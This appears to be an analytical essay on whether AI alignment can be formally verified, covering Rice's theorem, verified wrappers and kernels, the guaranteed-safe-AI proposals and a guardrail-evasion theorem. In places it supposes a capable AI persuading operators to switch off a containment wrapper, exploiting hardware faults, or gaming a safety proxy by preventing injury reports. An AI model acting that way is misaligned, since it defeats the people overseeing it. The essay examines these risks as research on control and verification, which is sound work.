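*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to address every way around the impossibility result. Its first part argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a fixed, highly expressive AI if the algorithm must never be wrong, always reach an answer and do so in a reasonable time.

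For systems that accept unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's first theorem. Any formal system adequate for reasoning about a general AI contains Peano arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it is incomplete. A verifier that works in such a system will therefore either fail to certify some safe AIs or issue false certificates.

A common reply is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a version of this reply to Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI to finite systems that always halt. He answers with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them.

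The proof again uses halting. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a finite grid with a row for each moment of time and a column for each memory cell. The first row is M's starting position, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and M has halted by the last row. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if M halts. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify each program that runs forever. Running programs identifies the ones that halt, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

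The question is decidable for one particular finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this and says the difficulty is then how much computation the answer takes. In the worst case the question is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for PSPACE-hard problems.

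In the second part, the system can rewrite itself. An operation Φ takes a program's text and returns the text of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will be safe, even given that the present one is. Adapting the reduction from halting to harm shows why. Suppose that the present version does nothing, but its text contains some program T that it never runs. Φ turns it into a version that simulates T and causes harm if T halts. The present version is safe, and the next version is safe exactly when T runs forever.

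He infers that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. He argues that having one AI supervise another does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. He also argues that less demanding methods can fail forever without anyone noticing. Testing, for example, could miss the problem every time if each new version behaved well on all the inputs people test and badly on others.

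### What undecidability implies about one program

Gumbau Mezquita states as a corollary of Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI, meaning one able to run any program, is undecidable. If the corollary is about a particular AGI, it does not follow, because Rice's theorem only rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. For a yes-or-no question about a single program, either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct, and the only difficulty is knowing which. People settle that with a proof or other evidence, and Rice's theorem does not rule out either for a given program.

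The same is true of equations. No algorithm decides, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. But 2x = 2y + 1 has none, because the left side would be even and the right side odd. This proof is valid even though the general problem is undecidable.

Undecidability implies that for every sound formal system, there are programs that never halt but that the system cannot prove never halt. For the same reason, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe, where a program is safe if it never enters any of a set of harmful states that a computer can recognise. But this does not tell us whether a particular program that somebody wants to use is one of them. That would take a reason specific to that program.

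A defender of the argument could keep the program fixed and vary its input. In Haider's account, the superintelligence can carry out any computation, and the state of the world can be arbitrarily complex. If R is one such program and D can be any of infinitely many inputs, then "Does R cause harm on D?" is an infinite family of questions about a single program, and that family can be undecidable.

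However, this can happen only if R causes harm on infinitely many inputs. If R never caused harm, a program that always printed "no" would answer every question correctly. If R caused harm on finitely many inputs, a program could store a list of them. So the undecidability of harm over all inputs never prevents us from proving that a safe system is safe, because the problem is decidable for a safe system.

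Rice's theorem is therefore compatible with a useful verifier, a program that certifies other programs as safe only when it finds a proof and otherwise gives no answer. Such a verifier will fail to certify some safe programs, but their designers can rewrite them in a form that is easier to prove safe.

### A wrapper with a provable bound

Suppose that some program B takes an input and may output any whole number, or may never finish. One can put B inside another program, a wrapper, that works like this:

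1. Run B on the input for at most k steps.
2. If B has finished, take its output. Return 0 if the output is below 0, return 10 if it is above 10, and otherwise return it unchanged.
3. If B has not finished, return 0.

The wrapper always returns a number from 0 to 10, because every branch does. It always finishes, because it runs B for only k steps and then does a little more work. The proof uses no facts about B, so it holds whether B is a sorting routine, a trained neural network or a program that an enemy wrote.

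By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program B whether B ever outputs a number above 10. But when B runs inside the wrapper, the output never exceeds 10, whichever program B is.

The limit k may grow with the length of the input. If B always finishes within the limit and only outputs numbers from 0 to 10, the wrapper returns exactly what B would have returned. The bound is then provable for the wrapped program even if nobody can prove it for B. Whether a proof of this property exists can therefore depend on a program's code rather than its behavior.

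The bound does not imply that the number is correct or useful. If the number is a dose of a drug in milligrams, 10 might kill one patient, and the default of 0 might leave another without treatment. The proof also assumes that the wrapper counts B's steps correctly and gives B no other way to act, such as a network connection. Nobody has a test for whether an output will harm people that is as easy as checking whether a number lies between 0 and 10. This problem is familiar in security work. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes Wei Dai's fear that a design will be shown to be safe and that the formal notion of safety will then turn out to be wrong.

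### A verified operating-system kernel

People have proved much more demanding properties of real software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof about a kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages memory and controls what other programs can access. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein and colleagues specified how it should behave and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, to show that the C code always follows the specification. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes, given the assumptions of the proof.

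The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors and proved that a suitably configured kernel keeps programs from reading or altering one another's data. These proofs do not cover information that leaks through timing, for example when one program infers what another is doing from how long an operation takes.

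seL4 is a counterexample to the step from incompleteness to unverifiability. Isabelle/HOL can express all of Peano arithmetic, so if it is consistent there are true statements that it does not prove. That did not prevent it from proving this one. The kernel also runs other programs about which nobody has proved anything, and its guarantees hold whatever those programs do, as the wrapper's bound holds for any B.

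The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the whole effort took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The designers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind.

### Trained networks and systems too large to search

Nobody designs large language models to make their behaviour provable. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but it produces no argument that someone could turn into a proof. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove such a model safe in any broad sense, and, unlike Rice's theorem, it is specific to these systems.

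But the obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not incompleteness. A trained network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, or piece of text, that it outputs. If the length of its inputs and outputs is limited, every question about what it might output is decidable, because one could try all the inputs. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to try.

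A proof can cover a continuous range of inputs without checking them one by one. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, gave such proofs for small networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, from a prototype of a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The paper also showed that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. Current language models are larger by many orders of magnitude, and it is much harder to say precisely what they should never do.

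Gumbau Mezquita's hardness result has the same limitation as Rice's theorem, since it concerns the worst case in a family of problems. If the usual conjectures in computer science are true, such a theorem implies that no fast method works for every finite system, but it does not identify the systems for which every proof is too long to find. A kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, too many for any computer to examine, yet the proof of the wrapper's bound is a few lines long however much memory B uses.

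The evidence that large networks are hard to verify comes from practice. People have tried to verify them and have succeeded only with small networks or narrow properties. Legg reached a similar conclusion separately from his theorem, expecting theories of very general prediction to be so complex that progress would have to come mainly from experiments. That seems a better description of the difficulty than the claim that a proof is impossible.

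### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita is right that a certificate for one version of a system does not by itself cover later versions. This matters for any system that continues to learn after testing, but it does not rule out a guarantee that lasts while the system's behaviour keeps changing.

Suppose B can rewrite itself but cannot modify the wrapper. B might learn from experience, or a far more capable program might replace it. The outputs of the whole system will change, perhaps in ways nobody can predict, but they will stay between 0 and 10 after every update, and the original proof covers all the later versions.

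Gumbau Mezquita discusses such arrangements as forms of containment, including shielding, in which a fixed component blocks unsafe actions, and proof-carrying code, in which each new program comes with a proof that the computer can check. He says that each gives up the generality of the updates, a limit on verification time, or the exactness of the guarantee. The wrapper restricts the updates, since none may remove it, but it doesn't restrict what B can compute within the time limit. It is therefore misleading to say that only a narrow AI can have a lasting certificate.

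The assumption that B cannot interfere with the wrapper may be the weak point. A capable system might exploit a hardware fault or persuade an operator to switch the wrapper off. A proof about the program does not rule this out, because it assumes that the hardware and the operators behave as expected. Whether a given system could do these things depends on the system and its surroundings, and Rice's theorem gives no information about that.

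The claim that supervision never ends overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Finding a proof that a new version is safe may take great intelligence, but the system that proposes the update can do that work. The checker only has to compare each step with the rules, so it can be a small fixed program that people can examine rather than a general AI. Löb's theorem creates a real difficulty when a system has to trust a successor because of what the successor will prove, but not when an update comes with a direct proof of a fixed property, such as the wrapper's bound.

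A checker of this kind will refuse some updates that are in fact safe, because its formal system does not prove that they are.

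## Provable is not the same as true, and proved is not the same as safe

A claim that a formal system cannot prove may still be true. People who argue from incompleteness to AI risk often overlook this, and mathematicians sometimes do too. *Goldbach's Conjecture*, an article in the bulletin of the Irish Mathematical Society, reports that any choice of axioms leaves some truths unproved, and then adds that further axioms "may make such statements true". Adding axioms can make a statement provable but does not change whether it is true. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and if some such number is not, adding an axiom will not make it one.

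In *Goedel: truth and misinterpretations*, a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics points out that "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is mathematically equivalent to the conjecture itself. The contributor compares the idea that a statement may be true but not provable to the everyday remark "Even if John is at home, he will not necessarily answer the phone."

People also make the opposite mistake, when they take a proof about a program to show that nobody will get hurt.

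### Claims that a finite run can refute

Goldbach's conjecture, like the claim that a computation never halts, is finitely refutable, meaning that if it were false, a finite computation would show it. Anyone could confirm that an even number is a counterexample by checking that no pair of smaller primes adds up to it.

The claim "Program P never enters a harmful state" is also finitely refutable if a fixed test can determine at each step whether P's current state is harmful. If P ever enters such a state, running P up to that step and applying the test refutes the claim. If P accepts inputs, a counterexample is an input and a number of steps.

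Let S be the claim that P never enters a harmful state. If a claim of this kind is independent of Peano arithmetic, it is true.

1. Suppose S is false. Then P is in a harmful state at some step t.
2. The first t steps of P are a finite calculation. Peano arithmetic can reproduce it line by line, so it proves "P is in a harmful state at step t".
3. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes S.
4. So if Peano arithmetic does not refute S, S is true. If S is independent, Peano arithmetic does not refute it.

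This assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but so does calling S independent, because an inconsistent system refutes everything. Knowing only that Peano arithmetic fails to prove S is not enough, because a consistent system also fails to prove some false claims.

The argument is older than Gödel's theorems. Podnieks (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, traces it to the French mathematician Paul Lévy, who wrote in 1926 that Fermat's last theorem might be unprovable but that nobody would ever prove it unprovable. A proof that it could be neither proved nor refuted would show that it has no counterexample, and would therefore prove the theorem.

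The same applies to an AI system. Suppose someone showed that the claim "this program never enters a harmful state" is independent of Peano arithmetic. They would also have proved, in whatever stronger system they used, that the program never enters one. So nobody can prove both that a particular program is safe in this sense and that no proof could establish its safety.

### Claims that something eventually happens

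"The program eventually responds to every request" is different. If a program has been silent for a million steps, it may still respond at the next one, so no finite run refutes the claim. Two programs show that independence then tells us nothing about truth:

- On request n, the first program writes out the Goodstein sequence that starts from n, and responds when the sequence reaches 0. By Goodstein's theorem it responds to every request, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.
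- On any request, the second program searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic for a proof of 0 = 1, and responds when it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program never responds. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it never responds, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

If Peano arithmetic is sound, then for both programs it neither proves nor refutes the claim that the program always responds. The claim is true only of the first program.

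Lévy's own contrasting example was Euler's constant, a number close to 0.577. Nobody knows whether it is algebraic, meaning that it solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Calculating more digits can rule out individual equations, but there are infinitely many, and no number of digits can confirm that an equation holds exactly. Lévy thought it was not absurd to imagine a proof that we will never know the answer.

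Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "The program responds to every request within 1,000 steps" is finitely refutable, and it is usually closer to what people want. In formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software, a "safety" property is a requirement whose violations each happen at some definite point, and a "liveness" property is a requirement that something eventually happens. Much of what people mean by AI safety fits neither category, because no one has a test for harm that a computer could apply at each step.

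### What an incomplete verifier costs

A verifier that searches for proofs in a consistent system containing Peano arithmetic never certifies an unsafe program, because such a system cannot prove a false claim that a finite computation could refute.

In the terms of Gumbau Mezquita's result, this means giving up completeness. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the undecidability argument does not rule out practical safety work.

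Programmers use incomplete verifiers every day. A type checker rejects a program if it cannot confirm that each operation receives the right kind of data. A reader commenting on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* points out that in languages such as Coq, any program that passes the type checker is certain to halt. The type checker also rejects some programs that would halt.

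How serious it is for a verifier to reject some safe programs depends on which ones it rejects. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and enters a harmful state if it finds one. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, but no verifier can certify it without a proof of the conjecture. Rejecting this program is a small loss, because the programmer can delete the harmful branch. The loss would be far greater if the verifier rejected every program capable enough to be worth running. Rice's theorem does not establish how useful the rejected programs are.

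Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and suggest building AI systems only from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They argue that the guarantee should come from the design rather than a later test. This works for properties that persist when components are combined. If every component returns a number from 0 to 10, so does any chain of them. But many harms are cumulative. Even if a component transfers at most £100 each time it runs, a program that runs it a thousand times can empty an account.

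### Stronger systems and what they require us to trust

*Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?* raises the possibility that solving the safety problem is already provably impossible "with a single, formal system". But designers need to prove only that one program is safe, and they can choose the formal system for the proof.

Suppose a program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and enters a harmful state only if it finds one. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this program is safe, but set theory can. So can Peano arithmetic with its own consistency added as an axiom, and the proof is almost immediate.

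Anyone who relies on a proof in a stronger system has to trust that system. For finitely refutable claims, it is enough to trust that the system is consistent, even if some of its theorems are false. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but proves some false theorems. A verifier based on this system would wrongly conclude that the contradiction-seeking program enters a harmful state, so it would reject a safe program, but it would never certify an unsafe one. It could not be trusted to verify that a program will respond, because it would also wrongly conclude that the program that responds only after finding a contradiction will eventually respond.

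Adding axioms lets a verifier certify more safe programs, but the new axioms might be wrong. If they made the system inconsistent, it would certify every program, including unsafe ones. In practice this risk seems small compared with others. The proof assistants that engineers use are already much stronger than Peano arithmetic, and an error in the hardware or the specification is far more likely than a contradiction in set theory.

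One can consistently add either "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation to Peano arithmetic, but a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic either finds one or does not, whichever axiom people choose. Incompatible axioms give different predictions about the program, and at most one prediction is right. According to a review by the philosopher Richard Zach, some people nevertheless take the existence of incompatible extensions as a sign of a "postmodern condition" in mathematics, in which many different systems exist side by side. Franzén discussed this conclusion in his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to its Use and Abuse*.

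Other entries in Franzén's catalogue are cruder, such as the claim, common on the internet, that Gödel showed the Bible to be either inconsistent or incomplete. The theorems do not apply to the Bible because it is not a formal system of arithmetic. *Gödel's Theorem*, a page in an online notebook last updated in 2025, criticizes people for treating the result as a profound limit on knowledge in general, when it applies to deduction from axioms, which is only one source of knowledge. The page quotes the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's remark that the result "casts absolutely no shadow on the notion of truth".

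The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued that because a physical theory contains arithmetic, Gödel's theorems show that no physical theory can be complete. Franzén replied that the theorems establish incompleteness only in the arithmetical part, and leave open whether the theory describes physical reality completely. Zach agrees but finds Franzén too dismissive, since it is a serious question what a physical theory would have to prove to count as complete. Claims about AI safety raise a similar question. To prove that a machine will not hurt anyone, one needs a mathematical description of the machine, of people and of everything that connects them, which is hard to get for reasons other than incompleteness.

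### Whether a missing proof means a flaw

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that checks the proofs and runs nothing without one. AI systems would write the code and the proofs. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms, but the deployed code would generally be ordinary software, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. People would control the specification and the proof checker, and would need to understand both, but not the proofs. The paper cites an existing checker of about 300 lines that can check any proof in standard set theory.

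Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving an AI safe is the only path to control that comes with a guarantee. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which they distinguish from his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem states that if a statement is true in every model of some axioms (every structure in which the axioms are true), the axioms prove it. They add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI might find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

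The completeness theorem does not show that a program can cause harm whenever its safety is unprovable. It implies that an unprovable claim fails in some model of the axioms, but that model may contain more than the ordinary whole numbers. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and enters a harmful state if it finds one. In some model of Peano arithmetic the program reaches that state, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number, which no computer can complete. In fact, if Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove that a program with unlimited memory never enters a harmful state, then the program never enters one.

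The machine's finiteness does support the conclusion, without the completeness theorem. If a fixed program has limited memory, one can in principle list every state it can reach. If none of them is harmful, the list proves the program safe. So a safety claim of this kind about a single finite machine is false if it has no proof, and incompleteness is no obstacle.

But "no proof" here means no proof of any length, including proofs too long for any computer to store. People can observe only that nobody has found a proof, which is much weaker. A machine might be safe even if every proof of its safety is astronomically long. No attacker, however intelligent, could then find a flaw, because none would exist.

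Tegmark and Omohundro also have an argument that doesn't depend on any theorem. Without a proof, people have to rely on belief or evidence, and an intelligent adversary can manipulate both. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that anyone can get them for the properties that matter most.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

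In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, since the designers may not know which distribution is right. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a range people have agreed to permit.

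Dalrymple and colleagues do not mention Gödel, but their definition allows for cases in which no proof is found. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does not, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 and above strong enough. At level 8, the verifier explores the system's possible states and can measure after a finite time how much remains unexplored.

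Incompleteness also affects probabilistic claims. "The probability of failure is below one in a million" is a mathematical claim about the model, and a formal system may be unable to prove it even if it is true. Probabilistic claims still help because designers who cannot prove a strong claim can often prove a weaker one that is still useful.

The bigger limitation is that the proof holds only "according to the world model", which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps if the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, although the proof is equally valid in both cases.

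Attackers have reportedly already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any adequate model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. They add that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate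 models must be possible.

This last reply is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works, and it can drop any plan whose outcome it cannot predict. The verifier could likewise block every action whose outcome the model cannot predict, but this might rule out most of what people want from the system.

### Specifying harm and modelling the world

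In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. But a proof can only show what follows from a physical theory and a description of the situation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of Yampolskiy's paper on control, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

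Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that current theories are extremely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. But they acknowledge the harder problem that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

This is close to the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very difficult for software to obtain accurate enough models and data. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.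 He is very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that refuse to produce a sequence without a proof that it is safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring someone to verify that DNA is safe for humans is like asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can compute.

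One of the easier tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues list is to build a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. If this means the sequences on a fixed list, the claim is finitely refutable, and proving it takes ordinary software verification plus some assumptions about the machine. But the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. The claim that it cannot make any dangerous pathogen sounds similar but is harder to prove, and a proof of the first claim is no evidence for it.

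Harm is also difficult to define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an AI assistant detects a gas leak and stays silent, and the tenant falls ill. The silence caused harm if the default is a healthy tenant, but not if the default is what would have happened without the assistant, because the tenant would have fallen ill anyway. A verifier can use either default, but people have to choose which one. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say it would be challenging to implement in a complex world model.

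Designers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of reported injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a powerful system may find unintended ways to satisfy the stand-in, for example by preventing people from reporting injuries. The proof that the system meets its specification would still be correct.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a blog post about the formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), shows how assumptions can accumulate. The original text states that if all cars follow the rules, accidents will happen only if sensors are wrong. Later edits add the assumptions that no pedestrian jumps out in front of the car, that nobody does anything else illegal that the car cannot avoid, and that no meteor or lightning strikes it. Another edit changes the claim from the cars not having accidents to the cars not causing them. A car that never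 causes accidents would still be a great improvement, but a passenger who heard that it was "provably safe" would probably expect more.

Both sides agree about much of this. Tegmark and Omohundro say that work on provable safety isn't premature, even though nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans", because there are large gains in areas such as cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce formally verified tools and software. The two sides disagree about whether success there will extend to systems that act in an open world, and Gödel's theorems don't help settle that question.

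### The research programme in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for producing AI systems with guarantees. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published on 28 November, the programme's leadership said it had stopped the selection process for that part. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists Technical Area 2 as cancelled in a "strategic pivot".

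Technical Area 1, which builds tools, has grown instead. It had concentrated on systems that control physical equipment, but its broader scope now includes verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the updated plan, describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products much faster than before. The programme will apply the tools to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser.

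ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, not to doubts about guaranteed safety. Still, the programme has moved towards problems where the specification is relatively clear and the world model mostly describes a computer. Critics thought formal verification could handle these problems. If AI agents make proofs easy to produce, writing the right specification will be a larger share of the remaining work.

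### Not provable here, not known, not the case

Someone who says that an AI system "cannot be proved safe" may mean that a particular formal system contains no proof that it is safe, that nobody knows whether it is safe, or that it is unsafe. The difference is clear for programs that search for something and enter a harmful state only if they find it.

The contradiction-seeking program is safe, and mathematicians can prove this in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic. Nobody knows whether the Goldbach program is safe, or whether Peano arithmetic can prove that it is. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, which is strong evidence that it is safe. Aaronson's *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* notes that many unproved statements seem to have a fully convincing heuristic explanation. Such evidence may be a good reason to believe a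 safety claim too.

Evidence from checked cases can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every number n above 1, at least half the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. The conjecture held for every number anyone had checked, but in 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved it false. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. A program that searches for a counterexample is therefore unsafe, and Peano arithmetic can prove this from a record of the program's run.

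In 1950 nobody could prove either the Goldbach program or the Pólya program safe, but an engineer could not have learned from this which one was dangerous. The Pólya program had no proof of safety because it was unsafe, not because of incompleteness.

Present-day AI systems are mostly in the position those two programs were in then. A regulator might reasonably refuse to allow a powerful system without a proof, because a mistake could do so much harm. That decision would be about who should bear the risk while nobody knows the answer, and it would not need support from Gödel's theorems.

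## Actions are not theorems

Most AI systems act without first proving a theorem, though they can still make bad choices. A spam filter adds up weights for the words in an email and blocks the email if the total is too high. A chess program scores positions and plays the move with the best score. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

Incompleteness limits which sentences a formal system can prove. To draw a conclusion about safety from this, an argument has to show that the agent's actions depend on its proofs, because safety depends on what the agent does. Several Gödelian arguments leave this step out. Dennett made a related complaint about Lucas, that people do much more than utter theorems.

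One could reply, correctly in one sense, that everything a program does is a computation and that computations correspond to proofs. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that every computation that ends has a formal derivation that records it. If a filter blocks a prompt after 5,000 steps, Peano arithmetic proves the sentence "this filter blocks this prompt". Since every finite run has such a proof, incompleteness doesn't rule out any action. The sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove are of other kinds, such as some true claims that a computation never ends, and an agent can usually act without settling those.

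### Chaitin's form of incompleteness

A recent argument about guardrails relies on a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Chaitin's version concerns the complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than that will output it.

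There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one string, so all but finitely many strings have a complexity above n. But if n is large enough, a consistent formal system F that includes elementary arithmetic cannot prove this of any particular string. The proof works like Legg's for predictors. A program searches F for a proof that some string x has a complexity above n, and outputs x if it finds one. For large n, this program is shorter than n bits. For example, if n were 10,020 and the rest of the program took up 10,000 bits, the whole program would have about 10,014 bits. If it output x, F would have proved a falsehood that it could also refute, so F would be inconsistent.

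The unprovable truths here are claims about how far a string can be compressed, regardless of what the string means. They are finitely refutable in the sense that, if the claim that x is complex were false, a short program that outputs x would refute it.

### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses Chaitin's method in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* to argue that some prompts will evade any guardrails. The preprint dates from December 2025 (Vassilev, 2025), and the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

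A policy Π divides prompts into acceptable ones, which the AI system processes, and unacceptable ones, which it blocks. Vassilev calls a system aligned if it keeps to this division and secure if attackers cannot force it to do otherwise. His checker takes a statement T and a candidate proof p, and accepts only if T is true and p proves it. His main theorem is that for every checker, some truth related to the unacceptable prompts has no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

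When he introduces the checker, his example of such a truth is "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". But the proof uses a different statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is an unacceptable prompt. It then proceeds as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because one can always make an unacceptable prompt longer.
2. Only finitely many of them have a program of at most n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
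3. An algorithm goes through the unacceptable prompts and the possible proofs in order of length. When the checker accepts a proof that some prompt x has no program of n bits or fewer, the algorithm outputs x.
4. For large n the algorithm is itself shorter than n bits, so it can never output such an x. The checker therefore accepts no proof of any of these truths.

Published responses have mostly repeated the conclusion without examining the proof, so the objections below are new except where they name a source.

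The truth the checker cannot verify is about the complexity of x. A long string of random letters is complex and usually harmless. A one-line request for instructions to build a weapon has low complexity, because a program barely longer than the request can print it. So a checker that cannot measure a prompt's complexity may still easily recognise that the prompt is unacceptable.

Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition the system blocks x and x does not evade it. Even if we read the definition more generously, as covering the prompts that the policy is *meant* to block, some of which the filter might miss, the proof does not show that the filter misses x.

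A filter can also block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing a certain word will block such a prompt even if no formal system can establish how complex the prompt is. An operator can have the system reject any prompt it has not approved. A missing proof then leads to a refusal, which may be annoying but is not a breach.

The simplest counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion is a filter that blocks every prompt. All prompts then count as unacceptable, there are infinitely many of them, and each step of the proof still holds, but no prompt gets past the filter. The existence of an unverifiable truth therefore does not imply that any prompt evades the guardrails.

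The third step is also a problem because the algorithm needs a program that identifies all the unacceptable prompts up to a given length. Such a program would be a perfect filter for the policy. Searching through all strings instead repairs the proof, but the search then doesn't use the policy, and only Chaitin's theorem remains.

Vassilev justifies the connection between guardrails and proofs by saying that an AI system's every decision and action is based on computation, so one can treat truth and verification as strings and algorithms. He considers this a minimal assumption and the reason his result is more general than earlier ones. AI systems do compute, but computing a verdict on a prompt is different from proving a truth about it. The word filter, for example, computes its verdict by comparing letters.

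### Prompts of limited length

Real systems accept only a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window. Vassilev therefore gives a second theorem for prompts that fit in a finite window. He notes correctly that current windows are so large that nobody could test every prompt.

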